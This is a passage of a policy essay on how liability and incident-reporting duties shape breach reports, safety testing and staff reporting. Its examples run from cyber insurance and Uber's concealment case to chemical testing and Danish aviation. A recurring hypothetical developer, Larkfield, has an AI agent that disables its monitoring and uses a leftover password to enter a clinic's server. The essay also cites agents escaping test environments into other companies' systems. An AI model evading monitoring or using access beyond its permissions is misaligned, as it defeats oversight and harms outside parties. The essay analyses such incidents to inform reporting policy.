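To learn how these rules affect investigations in practice, Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 30- to 60-minute interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They recruited heavily from firms that insurers approve to handle breaches, and reached 70% of the law firms and 65% of the security firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers. They didn't interview companies' own general counsel. Early participants were uncomfortable with audio recording, so one researcher took notes instead. The team later sent all participants a summary to check, and coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

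All 23 lawyers said they didn't always encourage investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups." One lawyer had received written reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One ruling and in at most a quarter afterward.

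Lawyers also edit the reports. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Recommendations worry lawyers most, because if a client receives nine and carries out only three, a future plaintiff can cite the other six against it.

The most instructive incidents are the least likely to be documented in writing. Several lawyers said they would avoid a report when the client's security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely, but might commission one when the attackers had overcome good defenses. One lawyer ordered full reports only when nobody was affected and no theft of personal information had to be disclosed, so that lawyer's clients got no full report on incidents they had a duty to disclose.

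Oral briefings preserve some of the lessons. Many lawyers thought they were enough, but most investigators disagreed. One investigator pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them. Staff who hear a briefing may also leave before the company finishes the repairs. Technical teams often need a written recommendation from an outsider to persuade executives to pay for better security.

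Legal caution also affects the investigation. Some lawyers prefer a security firm that has never worked with the client because a court is more likely to see its work as legal support. That firm must then learn the client's network during the emergency. Some lawyers require a lawyer to be copied on every email. One investigator said evidence could disappear while the team waited for a lawyer to pass on a question.

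### Who doesn't get the findings

The company's own technical staff can also be left out. Most of the lawyers limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, partly so they could later tell a court that the investigation served a legal purpose. Employees who knew the network well might join a call to answer questions and then have to leave.

Insurers almost never received written findings, even though they often paid for the investigation. One broker described lawyers who presented slides to insurers but wouldn't let them keep copies or photograph the screen. Insurers mostly accepted this because they would also have to pay if a customer won a lawsuit. As a result, they know less about which precautions prevent attacks and have less basis for rewarding companies that take them. Auditors and business partners faced similar restrictions.

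Lawyers treated regulators differently depending on what each could do to the client. One lawyer always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission because the client would have to deal with the agency again. Many thought it wasn't worth cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they saw as either too understaffed to bring a case or likely to punish even companies that cooperated. A state insurance regulator could usually get the information it wanted from insurers that had suffered breaches because it could threaten to revoke their licenses.

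Another regulator told Schwarcz and colleagues that it rarely obtained reports and often didn't need them, because a phone call and an executive summary were enough to decide whether a company had broken the law. A summary is much less useful to an agency that wants to teach other companies how to avoid the same failure, so lawyers' caution may harm learning more than it harms enforcement.

### The Uber case

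Lawyers who limit what an investigator writes are usually acting within the law, but hiding an incident from a government investigation can be a crime. Joseph Sullivan, the former security chief of the ride-hailing company Uber, was convicted for doing so.

According to *USA v. Sullivan* (2025), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a hacker found a login key in 2014 in publicly visible code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The hacker used the key to get into Uber's private data store and take information about tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC began investigating the company's security. Uber hired Sullivan in 2015, and he gave a presentation to FTC staff and testified about how the company encrypted its data.

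In October 2016 hackers broke into Uber's private GitHub account, found more keys of the same kind and downloaded about 600,000 unencrypted names and driver's license numbers. Uber had a "bug bounty" program, which paid outside researchers for finding weaknesses in its systems. Sullivan and other staff used it to pay the hackers $100,000 in return for deleting the data and signing a nondisclosure agreement that described the theft as research. Nobody told the FTC, and Sullivan then approved new statements to the agency saying that such data was encrypted.

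Uber's breach stayed secret for about a year. When the company appointed a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The new chief executive found out the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC withdrew from a settlement it had accepted and drew up another with more reporting obligations.

A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, the crime of knowingly concealing someone else's felony. *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (2025) reports that he received three years' probation in 2023 and that the incident affected 57 million customers. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to its *Order List* (2026).

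Two of the appeals court's conclusions matter for other executives. Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to tell the FTC anything. The court held that the jury must have found that he caused Uber, which did have a duty, to withhold the information, and that this was enough for obstruction. It did not decide whether someone without such a duty can commit obstruction by staying silent. The court also rejected the argument that the nondisclosure agreement made the hackers' access lawful, because a company can't authorize a break-in after it has happened.

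Uber appeared to have an interest in keeping the breach secret because it was close to settling with the FTC. But prosecutors charged Sullivan over the concealment, not the breach itself, so prompt disclosure would probably have spared him a criminal case. Such personal liability could counteract a company's incentive to hide incidents when disclosure would hurt it in other matters, at least for an executive who thinks the secret will come out.

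The case is less of a threat to AI executives than it may seem. The obstruction charge required a pending federal proceeding that Sullivan knew about, and the misprision charge required that someone else had committed a felony. If no federal agency was investigating Larkfield, and the only intruder was its own agent, neither charge would obviously fit. An executive who hid the event would mainly expose the company to a fine under the state AI laws. That would change if a federal agency opened an investigation and Larkfield gave it misleading answers.

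One conviction doesn't show that security chiefs now report more incidents. They might, or they might call outside lawyers sooner so that they no longer have to decide whether to report.

### The same argument about AI

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that fear of lawsuits already discourages AI companies from keeping records of harm. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and had hoped that companies would contribute to a network of such collections, but eight years later they mostly haven't. He thinks this is because a record of AI harms documents what a plaintiff has to prove, and the plaintiff could obtain it through discovery.

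Companies instead keep what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These hold some of the same information without describing anything as a harm. Larkfield's engineer would create one by recording the edited monitor as a logging fault. An analogue may get a fault repaired, but someone searching later for cases of agents evading monitoring would probably miss it.

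McGregor explains why companies' lawyers are worried by citing a March 2026 verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar suits pending, and cases against Character.AI and OpenAI. He does not say that an AI company's incident log was used as evidence in any of these cases, so the Capital One ruling better illustrates how a plaintiff can obtain a company's internal analysis.

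He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This might get more incidents recorded, but the people who have to fix a failure then hear about it through a lawyer. Forensic investigators complained to Schwarcz and colleagues about this arrangement, comparing it to a game of telephone because lawyers often garbled or left out technical recommendations.

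Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, writing that companies trying to limit liability bury forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They see evidence of this in cyber insurance and no reason to think AI will be different, and they want governments to change liability and discovery rules. They offer no new data on AI companies. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks. McGregor is also one of the report's many co-authors, so the two publications aren't independent support for the claim.

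Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, raised the same concern about a proposed national database of AI incidents. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) reports his view that reporting could lead to litigation and that, if so, the proposal would be unlikely to succeed. His prediction is as much about politics as about company behavior, and the article gives no evidence for it. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the nonprofit behind the proposal, replied that a well-designed system would reduce the risk of litigation. Companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably, and a company that took part, learned from others' incidents and made improvements would have the records to show it.

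Thierer and Jeanmarie could both be right, about different companies. After Larkfield reads about another developer's stolen password, the record helps Larkfield in court if the company replaces its own password, but helps the clinics if it does nothing.

AI companies' conduct is hard to interpret. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, under the Act. Fear of lawsuits might explain this, but the institute suggests that uncertainty about what the Act covers may be at least part of the reason. Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications although no federal statute clearly required it to. The applications were incomplete and left no obvious plaintiff, so the disclosure is compatible with McGregor's theory, which predicts silence mainly about events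 that hurt someone.

### Does liability suppress information?

The claim that liability suppresses reports can mean that companies fail to report incidents when the law requires it, or that they report incidents but avoid writing down why they happened. The interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues are good evidence that companies avoid writing down causes, but provide little evidence about whether companies fail to make required reports. American breach-notification laws require only limited information, so a company can notify everyone on time and still have no written account of the cause.

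Even for the second behavior, the evidence is only what people said they do. Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Some lawyers recalled asking for fewer reports after the Capital One ruling, which fits the theory, but at the same time ransomware was spreading and a few specialized law firms were handling breaches in bulk with a standard routine. A stronger test would compare written reports, or reports to regulators, before and after a change in liability, using an independent count of incidents.

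Companies kept commissioning security assessments before any breach, even though courts rarely protect these assessments and fear of discovery should therefore discourage them most. Most interviewees thought this danger was more theoretical than real, because the benefit of finding a weakness early far outweighs the small risk that a plaintiff will later use the assessment. Lawyers did soften the language of such assessments, and one told an investigator to leave a very bad one in draft. Legal exposure seems to suppress information most when a company sees little benefit in having it, as may happen once an attack is over.

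The fear also appears to be larger than the risk. Studies cited by Schwarcz and colleagues show that the vast majority of cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and relatively few of the resulting lawsuits reach discovery. Suppose, hypothetically, that one incident in 50 reaches discovery, and that a frank report then adds $1 million to the settlement. The report costs $20,000 on average. If it also cuts the chance of another $2 million breach by 2 percentage points, it saves $40,000 on average, so it is worth writing. But a lawyer hired to limit litigation will give more weight to the $20,000 cost than to the $40,000 saving.

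Schwarcz and colleagues suggest that the specialized law firms may also emphasize privilege to protect their own business, because a law firm has to run the response to a breach if confidentiality is the main concern. Investigators who depend on those firms for work have little reason to object. If the firms do have this motive, reducing companies' actual liability might change little unless their lawyers also changed their advice.

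Liability also has benefits. Schwarcz and colleagues accept that the threat of legal action can deter carelessness even though few cases succeed. For that reason, they would protect the investigation from discovery only if companies also had to disclose specific evidence about the breach. A company that expects legal action also has a reason to keep proof of its precautions, and insurance can strengthen that motive. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require structured forensic reports before paying large claims, and note that an adjuster without logs has little evidence besides the customer's own account. Schwarcz and colleagues found one insurer that had already drafted a clause requiring customers to hand over every investigator's report, though it was not yet pressing customers to accept it.

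Fear of liability encourages a company to keep records showing that it tested a system and responded quickly, but discourages records showing that it ignored a warning. Liability can therefore produce more paperwork overall while leaving the worst failures poorly documented. For example, an AI developer's files might contain thousands of successful safety tests but only a vague repair ticket for an incident in which an agent switched off its monitor.

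Lawsuits can also reveal safety information that a company would not have volunteered. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. However, claims data are incomplete because many cases settle out of court. Trout and colleagues also warn that the data can take a year or more to reach the people who could use them, by which time many of the lessons about AI will be out of date.

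## When a duty to report discourages testing

A company can keep an incident out of its files by telling investigators not to write it down, but it can also avoid discovering the incident. Duties like California's don't prevent this, because they start only at discovery. Lawmakers have a good reason to write them this way, since nobody can report what they don't know. But it gives companies a reason to run fewer tests, since discovering an incident can oblige them to report it.

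### What a reporting duty does to the value of a test

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, is considering a test that costs 1 and has a 30% chance of finding a fault. If the test finds one, Larkfield repairs it early, which is worth B to the company because it prevents a worse failure later. With no duty to report, Larkfield runs the test if

0.3B > 1

which means that B must be more than 3.33. Now suppose the law requires Larkfield to report any fault it finds, and each report costs it 10 in legal fees, lost customers and officials' questions. It runs the test only if

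0.3(B − 10) > 1

so B must be more than 13.33. The cutoff rises by the full 10 even though Larkfield pays for a report only 30% of the time, because it also gets the benefit of early repair only 30% of the time.

Whether the duty still helps the public depends on how many companies fall between the two cutoffs. Imagine 100 companies like Larkfield. For 60 of them, early repair is worth 20, and for the other 40 it is worth 8. Without a duty, all 100 run the test, and on average they repair 30 faults that nobody else hears about. With a duty, only the first 60 run it, and on average they repair and report 18 faults. The public gains 18 reports and loses 12 repairs, which is worthwhile if the faults are in software that thousands of other companies use, but not if each fault is peculiar to one company's system.

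Larkfield could also run the test and hide the result. In the earlier example, reporting cost it $0.5 million and silence cost $0.3 million on average, or 10 and 6 in units of $50,000. With those costs, Larkfield would test whenever B was more than 9.33 and repair any faults it found without reporting them. If the state raised the expected cost of silence above 10, Larkfield would report what it found, but it would test only when B was more than 13.33. Enforcing only the reporting duty more strictly can therefore increase the share of discovered faults that are reported while reducing the number discovered.

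### What the economic models predict

Economists first studied this problem in markets where a seller may have to tell buyers what it knows about a product. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) summarizes an early model, published by Matthews and Postlewaite in 1985, in which a seller who may stay silent will test the product and disclose everything, while a seller who must disclose any result won't test at all.

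A duty to disclose can discourage testing because it changes how buyers interpret silence. The model assumes that testing is free, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, so buyers expect a seller to have tested. If silence is legal, they suspect a silent seller of hiding a bad result, so the seller does better to publish even a mediocre one. If disclosure is compulsory, buyers infer that a silent seller hasn't tested and assume the product is average, so the seller has no need to test.

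Most tests cost money, and some produce information that is useful only to the seller. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that makes a thing more valuable from information that only reveals its value in advance. Sellers who can publish good results and withhold bad ones spend too much on testing. Mandatory disclosure removes that incentive, so Shavell favors it for sellers, and the reduction in testing is part of the benefit. He reaches the opposite conclusion for buyers. A mining company, for example, might never survey a piece of land if it had to tell the owner about any gold it found before making an offer.

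Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, apply the same reasoning to dangerous products. A firm doesn't know how much harm h its product will cause, but can find out at a cost that differs between firms. Buyers can't see whether it has done so. The firm's profit, π, falls as the harm that buyers expect goes up. Under mandatory disclosure, the information is worth

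E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

to the firm, which is its average profit when buyers know the true harm, minus its profit when they assume average harm. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm publishes a result only if it is better than what buyers infer from silence, written E(h|N). The information is then worth

∫[from 0 to E(h|N)] (π(h) − π(E(h|N))) f(h) dh

where f(h) describes how common each level of harm is. The second amount is always larger. A firm with bad news can hide among the firms that never tested, and a firm that never tested sells less because buyers suspect it of hiding something.

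An invented example that fits the model shows how large the difference can be. Half of all products are safe and half are risky. A firm earns 25 if buyers know its product is safe, 9 if they know it is risky and 16 if they assume it is average. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 25 or 9 with equal probability, which averages 17, so the test is worth 1. Under voluntary disclosure, if half of all firms test, buyers treat silence as a mildly bad sign and a silent firm earns 13.4. A firm that tests earns 25 by disclosing a good result or 13.4 by withholding a bad one, which averages 19.2, so the test is worth 5.8. A firm whose test costs 3 will therefore run it only if the law lets it withhold the result.

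Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for the public. Mandatory disclosure warns buyers about risky products and doesn't make them suspicious of firms that haven't tested. Voluntary disclosure leads to more tests, so buyers hear about more of the safe products. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which rule is better. They show that the choice makes no difference if firms must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were, because buyers then expect compensation and don't need to know the risk. If a government could perfectly control how much firms test, mandatory disclosure would be better, since it could no longer discourage testing.

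These models assume that the firm starts out knowing no more than its customers. Bar-Gill and Porat instead consider a homeowner who already suspects water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to check. If owners must disclose the findings, those with the strongest suspicions may skip the survey so that buyers can't distinguish them from everyone else, even where the survey would have led to useful repairs. The duty therefore discourages the searches most likely to find something. An engineer at Larkfield who has noticed odd gaps in a monitoring log is in much the same position as that homeowner.

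Mandatory incident reporting probably discourages testing more than mandatory disclosure does in these market models. Firms in those models still have some reason to test because a good result helps them sell. A developer that searches its logs and finds nothing has little to advertise, so its main reason to look must be the value of fixing problems early.

### Making ignorance expensive

A legislature that doesn't want to weaken the reporting duty can penalize companies for not testing. In the example, a company that gains nothing from early repair has the least reason to test. Testing costs it 1, plus a 30% chance of paying 10 for a report, for an expected total of 4. If the expected penalty for not testing is more than 4, even this company will test.

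The weakness of a duty to test is that regulators have to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and that mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A company that must report whatever it finds has a reason not to test beyond what is required.

Liability for what a company should have known doesn't depend on an official list of tests. Suppose a fault Larkfield missed has a 50% chance of coming to light, and Larkfield then pays 20 because a reasonable test would have found it. Missing a fault now costs 10 on average, which cancels out the cost of reporting one, and the cutoff for testing returns to 3.33. If the fault had only a 20% chance of coming to light, the payment would have to be 50 to have the same effect. A court would also have to decide afterward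 which tests a careful developer would have run, which is hard when the tests keep changing.

New York's RAISE Act takes a small step in this direction by starting its 72-hour reporting period once a developer has a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer that has seen alarming signs can't delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. But this wording gives developers no reason to look for such signs.

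A company can save money by not looking for harm it has caused, even when it is liable for that harm whether or not it knows about it. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes how the Coors Brewing Company paid for a review of its Colorado brewery, which found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines over emissions it would otherwise never have known about.

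An audit makes an inspector's job easier because it leaves behind documents and well-informed employees. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, the government detects a violation 30% of the time if the company has audited itself and 15% of the time if it hasn't. If the government sets the fine so that a company that has audited itself expects to pay exactly the cost of the harm it causes, a company that hasn't expects to pay only half that cost.

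Pfaff and Sanchirico would fine companies more if they hadn't investigated themselves. A regulator can't easily observe how hard a company looked, but it knows how it caught the company. In their example, inspectors rely on a revealing internal document in 70% of cases against companies that audited themselves and in 20% of cases against companies that didn't. At those rates, the regulator could fine a company one and one-third times the harm if such a document exposed the violation, and eight times the harm if it didn't. The expected fine would then equal the harm whether or not the company audited itself.

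They also suggest an extra fine for any harm the company would have repaired if it had known. Criminal enforcement usually works the other way, punishing a company more harshly if it knew about a problem and left it alone.

Some evidence suggests that companies look harder for violations when the results are less likely to harm them. Guerrero and Innes compared American states between 1989 and 2003 and found that pollution tended to fall where the law kept self-audits out of court or gave limited immunity for violations that companies reported. They attribute this to more self-auditing, but this is an inference, because they measured pollution and government inspections rather than audits. Sweeping immunity raised pollution, because companies had less reason to prevent it.

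### Chemicals that nobody tested

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that American law gives chemical makers a reason not to study their own products. Someone who develops cancer can't sue successfully without research linking the disease to the product, and the manufacturer is in the best position to do that research. Without it, the plaintiff usually has no case, so a manufacturer that studies its product and finds a danger supplies the missing evidence against itself. Regulation adds to the incentive to avoid research, because a manufacturer that reports a worrying study can expect regulators to demand more studies or restrict sales, while one with no studies will probably escape their attention.

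Wagner relies on a 1984 National Research Council survey that found no toxicity information for about 80% of some 48,500 largely unregulated chemicals. The figure was 38% for pesticide ingredients and 25% for drug ingredients, both of which generally need testing and approval before sale. This comparison suggests that a duty to test works, but it is weaker evidence that a duty to report discourages testing. A cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the 1990s, competitors could use the results for free, and customers rarely asked for them, so manufacturers would have skipped many of these studies under any reporting rule.

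Her remedy combines a penalty with a reward. If a manufacturer couldn't show basic safety tests, a court would presume that its product caused the plaintiff's illness unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. If it had tested the product comprehensively and found it safe, nobody could sue it. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that courts treat the failure to test as a public nuisance in itself, so that a case could start before anyone got sick.

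The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 combined a reporting duty with very little compulsory testing. Section 8(e) requires a company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk of injury. The agency could order tests under a different section, but only after making findings about a chemical's risks or about how many people it reached. Wagner cites a government audit that found the EPA had received complete test data for only six chemicals by 1989. Twenty years after section 8(e) took effect, the agency still hadn't issued regulations clarifying how much a company had to know before it was required to report.

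In 1991 the EPA offered companies a voluntary Compliance Audit Program. Companies that joined searched their own files for studies they should have submitted under section 8(e) and paid set penalties, capped at $1 million per company. They submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports.

The large number of late studies doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory, in which companies respond to a reporting duty by not testing. Chemical companies had plenty of worrying results but had either withheld them or decided that they didn't meet the vague standard. Both were easy while the EPA had little chance of finding out. The program couldn't show how many studies companies had decided not to run.

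### Research on children at Meta

Two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company had suppressed research into harm to children who used its virtual-reality products. They and other current and former employees had given Congress internal documents and alleged that Meta's lawyers had discouraged some studies and shaped or restricted others. Meta denied this, saying that the allegations used a few examples to create a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on the safety and well-being of young people.

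Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can approve many studies and still steer researchers away from the most dangerous questions. No incident-reporting law was involved, but American children's privacy law creates a similar incentive. A service aimed at a general audience needs a parent's consent to collect a child's data only if it actually knows that the user is under 13. A study that counted the under-13s in virtual reality could give a company that knowledge. The effect on research is hard to measure because a count of approved studies leaves out those that nobody proposed for fear that a lawyer would object.

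### Should developers have to report what goes wrong in testing?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI, recommends that developers report near misses, as well as incidents that happen during training, evaluation and internal use. Several of the most serious recent incidents happened at these stages. AI agents have broken out of test environments and entered other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The public learned of these incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies whose systems were entered and the developers themselves. A law that required reports only after someone outside the developer was hurt would not have covered most of these incidents.

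The objection is that developers choose how much to test, so a duty to report whatever goes wrong gives them a reason to test less. Larkfield could give an agent a week of realistic work with internet access, or it could run the agent for an hour in a simulated office. The shorter test would lead to fewer reports, but Larkfield would learn much less about its agent.

How much a duty to report discourages testing depends on what counts as an incident. If Larkfield tries to provoke a model into deceiving it and succeeds, the test has worked, and SB 53 doesn't require a report. If the agent leaves the test and gets into a clinic's server, the clinic needs to know, regardless of the test's purpose. Under a duty limited to escapes and harm to outsiders, developers wouldn't have to report an ordinary test that gave a bad result. The duty would still discourage realistic tests somewhat, because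 those are the ones an agent can escape from.

Some of GovAI's other recommendations would encourage testing, and one would discourage it. GovAI recommends that the law specify what data developers must preserve, which would let someone else examine the logs later even if the developer hadn't. It also suggests trying out legal protection for developers that report early and candidly, which would make finding a fault less risky for them. But it also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents, which would make each report more burdensome for the developer.

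The evidence on how AI developers would respond is indirect. A good study would compare how much they test, and how demanding the tests are, before and after a reporting duty begins. California's duty is less than a year old, and the state's public tally will count incidents rather than tests. Evidence from other industries is mixed. According to the interviews on cybersecurity, companies kept paying for security assessments that a plaintiff might later use against them, because finding a weakness early was worth much more than avoiding that risk. Chemical makers, however, left most of their products untested.

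AI developers are more like the first group when a failure would quickly annoy paying customers. A developer whose agent deletes users' files will lose business within days, whereas a chemical may take decades to cause cancer. But developers are more like the chemical makers when a failure is rare or mostly hurts other people, as when an agent disables a monitor unnoticed and uses someone else's server without permission. A reporting duty is therefore most likely to discourage testing for the failures that the state AI laws mainly address.

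The EU's AI Act partly guards against this, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, as well as to report incidents. California's law, as Singer and colleagues describe it in *Trust but Verify*, lets developers design their own ways of managing risk. From 2028, Illinois's penalties for breaking a published safety framework will make a promise to test enforceable, but they will also give developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

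## How outside duties affect reporting inside an organization

A company learns about many of its failures from the people who caused or saw them. If the engineer at Larkfield repairs the monitor's filter and tells nobody, the company has nothing to report. Her risks in speaking up differ from the company's, because she could lose her job or her colleagues' trust and, in some industries, be prosecuted. A law that makes the company report can increase or reduce those risks, depending on what happens to her account once it reaches the authorities.

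### What keeps staff quiet

Health care has the most research on this. *Patient Safety and Quality* (2008), a handbook for nurses from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians who fear discipline, malpractice suits and, after fatal mistakes, criminal charges. Some report an error only if it hurt a patient or they couldn't have covered it up. A later review, *The Effective Strategies to Avoid Medication Errors and Improving Reporting Systems*, puts the share of nurses who fail to report because they fear dismissal at around 16–20%. Errors also go unreported because forms take time, managers often give no feedback, and a nurse who catches a wrong dose before it reaches the patient may think there is nothing to report.

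Making reports compulsory doesn't remove these obstacles. Croatian hospitals have a legal duty to report certain serious events, but in 2014 only 49 of 63 delivered full reports, according to *Culture of Blame*, and the national total was 17 events. The study found that staff in two hospitals expected punishment for errors. Its assumption that a culture of blame explains the low numbers is plausible, but it didn't test other explanations.

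### Just culture

Organizations that want staff to admit mistakes have to decide which admissions they will punish. In the 1990s many of them tried "no-blame" policies. The British psychologist James Reason thought these were better than routine punishment but failed to deal with people who knowingly and repeatedly took dangerous risks. His alternative was a just culture, in which an organization doesn't punish honest mistakes that staff report but still punishes recklessness and intentional harm. Staff have to know in advance which conduct will be punished.

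The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) sets out James Reason's procedure for deciding whether someone is to blame. Managers first ask whether the person intended the harm, then whether drugs or alcohol were involved. Next they ask whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule and, if so, whether the rule was workable and correct. If the person did not knowingly break a rule, managers apply a "substitution test" by asking whether an equally competent and motivated colleague could have made the same error in the same circumstances. Finally, they check for a history of unsafe acts, which may mean the person needs training.

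Suppose the Larkfield engineer was responsible for the old password that the agent found. She had retired a server in the spring and left the password working. Her managers might learn any of the following:

- She followed the company's checklist, which didn't mention that password. A colleague with the same checklist would have left it too, so this is an honest mistake, and Larkfield should correct the checklist.
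- The checklist did mention it, but everyone on the team skipped that step because it took the build system offline for an hour and managers praised them for speed. This is a risky habit. Larkfield should make the step quicker and coach the whole team, including the managers.
- A colleague told her that an agent would be running on that network overnight and that the password still worked. She understood the danger and left it because she wanted to go home. This is reckless, and discipline is appropriate.

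The agent does the same thing in all three cases and the same patient ends up in hospital, so a manager who punished according to the outcome would treat them alike. Reason's procedure considers what the agent knew and what her employer had made normal. The risky habit is the hardest to judge because companies often have what the roadmap calls "yellow light" rules, which managers expect staff to break but enforce after an accident.

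Reason wrote in the roadmap's foreword that aviation organizations using this approach judged only about 10% of the actions that contributed to bad events to be culpable. In principle, staff could report the other 90% safely, but each employee has to guess which group her own action will fall into. Suppose she would lose her job if she reported the incident and was judged reckless, or if she hid it and was caught. She is better off reporting only if the first is less likely than the second. With a 20% chance of being caught, she is better off reporting if she puts the chance of being judged reckless at 10%, but not if she puts it at 30%. Staff therefore need a clear line between culpable and other actions as much as they need a lenient one.

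Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has worked as an airline pilot, argues that who draws the line matters more than where it falls. Someone has to judge whether conduct was "negligent" or "reckless", usually knowing how badly things turned out. This makes an outside reporting duty awkward for a company with a just culture. Larkfield can promise its engineer that it won't punish her for the unlisted password, but it can't promise what a prosecutor or a licensing board will do after reading its report.

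### What hospital leaders expected

*Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005) is the best-known survey on whether an outside duty to report discourages internal reports. It recorded what chief executives and chief operating officers thought would happen, using randomly selected hospitals in six American states in 2002 and 2003. According to HealthDay, Massachusetts and Colorado had mandatory reporting with some public disclosure, Pennsylvania and Florida had mandatory but confidential reporting, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system. Of 320 hospitals, 203 (63%) responded.

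Of the respondents, 69% thought a mandatory, non-confidential state system would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own system. 79% expected it to encourage lawsuits, and 73% thought it would have no effect on patient safety or make it worse. More than 80% wanted the state to keep the names of both the hospital and the staff involved confidential.

The low response rate doesn't account for this result, because 44% of the full sample would have expected less internal reporting even if every nonrespondent had disagreed. But these are the expectations of executives whose hospitals could be sued. Weissman and colleagues didn't count internal reports before and after a mandate, or ask nurses whether they would keep quiet. In the states with public disclosure, 22% of executives were willing to have the hospital named, compared with 4–6% elsewhere. Experience with disclosure may have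 made them less afraid of it, although most still opposed it.

When given hypothetical cases, more than 90% of the executives said their hospital would report a serious injury to the state. Far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor injury, even if they would tell the patient about it.

If the executives were right about their staff, a mandate could do damage that a regulator wouldn't notice. In the earlier example of the five decisions, 80% of events got through each of the first four steps, so the regulator received reports of 41%. Suppose a mandate raises the share that the company files from 80% to 95%, but fear reduces the share that staff pass upward from 80% to 65%. The regulator hears about 40% of events, almost the same as before, but the company's managers hear about 52% instead of 64%, so they have fewer failures to learn from.

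### Denmark's experiment with confidentiality

In 1997 a freedom-of-information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. By 1998 staff were filing half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents*, a presentation by one of the authority's directors (Christensen, 2007). Airlines complained, and the accident investigators stopped giving the authority extra information.

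Danish air traffic controllers were keeping quiet about losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In 2000 the head of their association explained the problem on prime-time television, and the following year parliament unanimously changed the law. Reporting became compulsory, but a controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline for the event. The immunity doesn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report and revealing a reporter's identity are both punishable, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains.

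The Danish rules also cover cases where one person's report exposes another's mistake. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller keeps the immunity only by reporting it too. A controller who hides an error therefore risks losing immunity if a pilot in either aircraft reports it. In the economic model's terms, the law reduced the disincentive to report and gave controllers reason to think that others would reveal what they hid.

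Controllers who are immune from punishment can still face consequences for reporting. SKYbrary notes that investigators at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, can give management a reporter's name if they see evidence of declining competence. The controller may then need retraining or have to stop working as a controller. Naviair treats this as a safety measure rather than a penalty, but a controller worried about keeping the job might not be reassured by that distinction.

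In the first year of Denmark's new reporting system, air traffic controllers' reports of losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but that comparison is misleading because controllers now had to report many more kinds of event. Denmark told the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, in *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) that reports of flight incidents had also increased by more than 75%. The increase lasted. Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, close to the 3,617 received in 2002.

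It is unclear how much of the increase after the 2001 law came from immunity, because Parliament made reporting compulsory, protected reporters and guaranteed confidentiality at the same time, and Naviair set up a new investigation department and promised controllers feedback on their reports. The earlier fall in reporting is better evidence about confidentiality, because the main change in 1997 was that outsiders could read the reports. But it is a single case from a small country, and Christensen's account doesn't include a count of the underlying incidents.

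### The Dutch controllers

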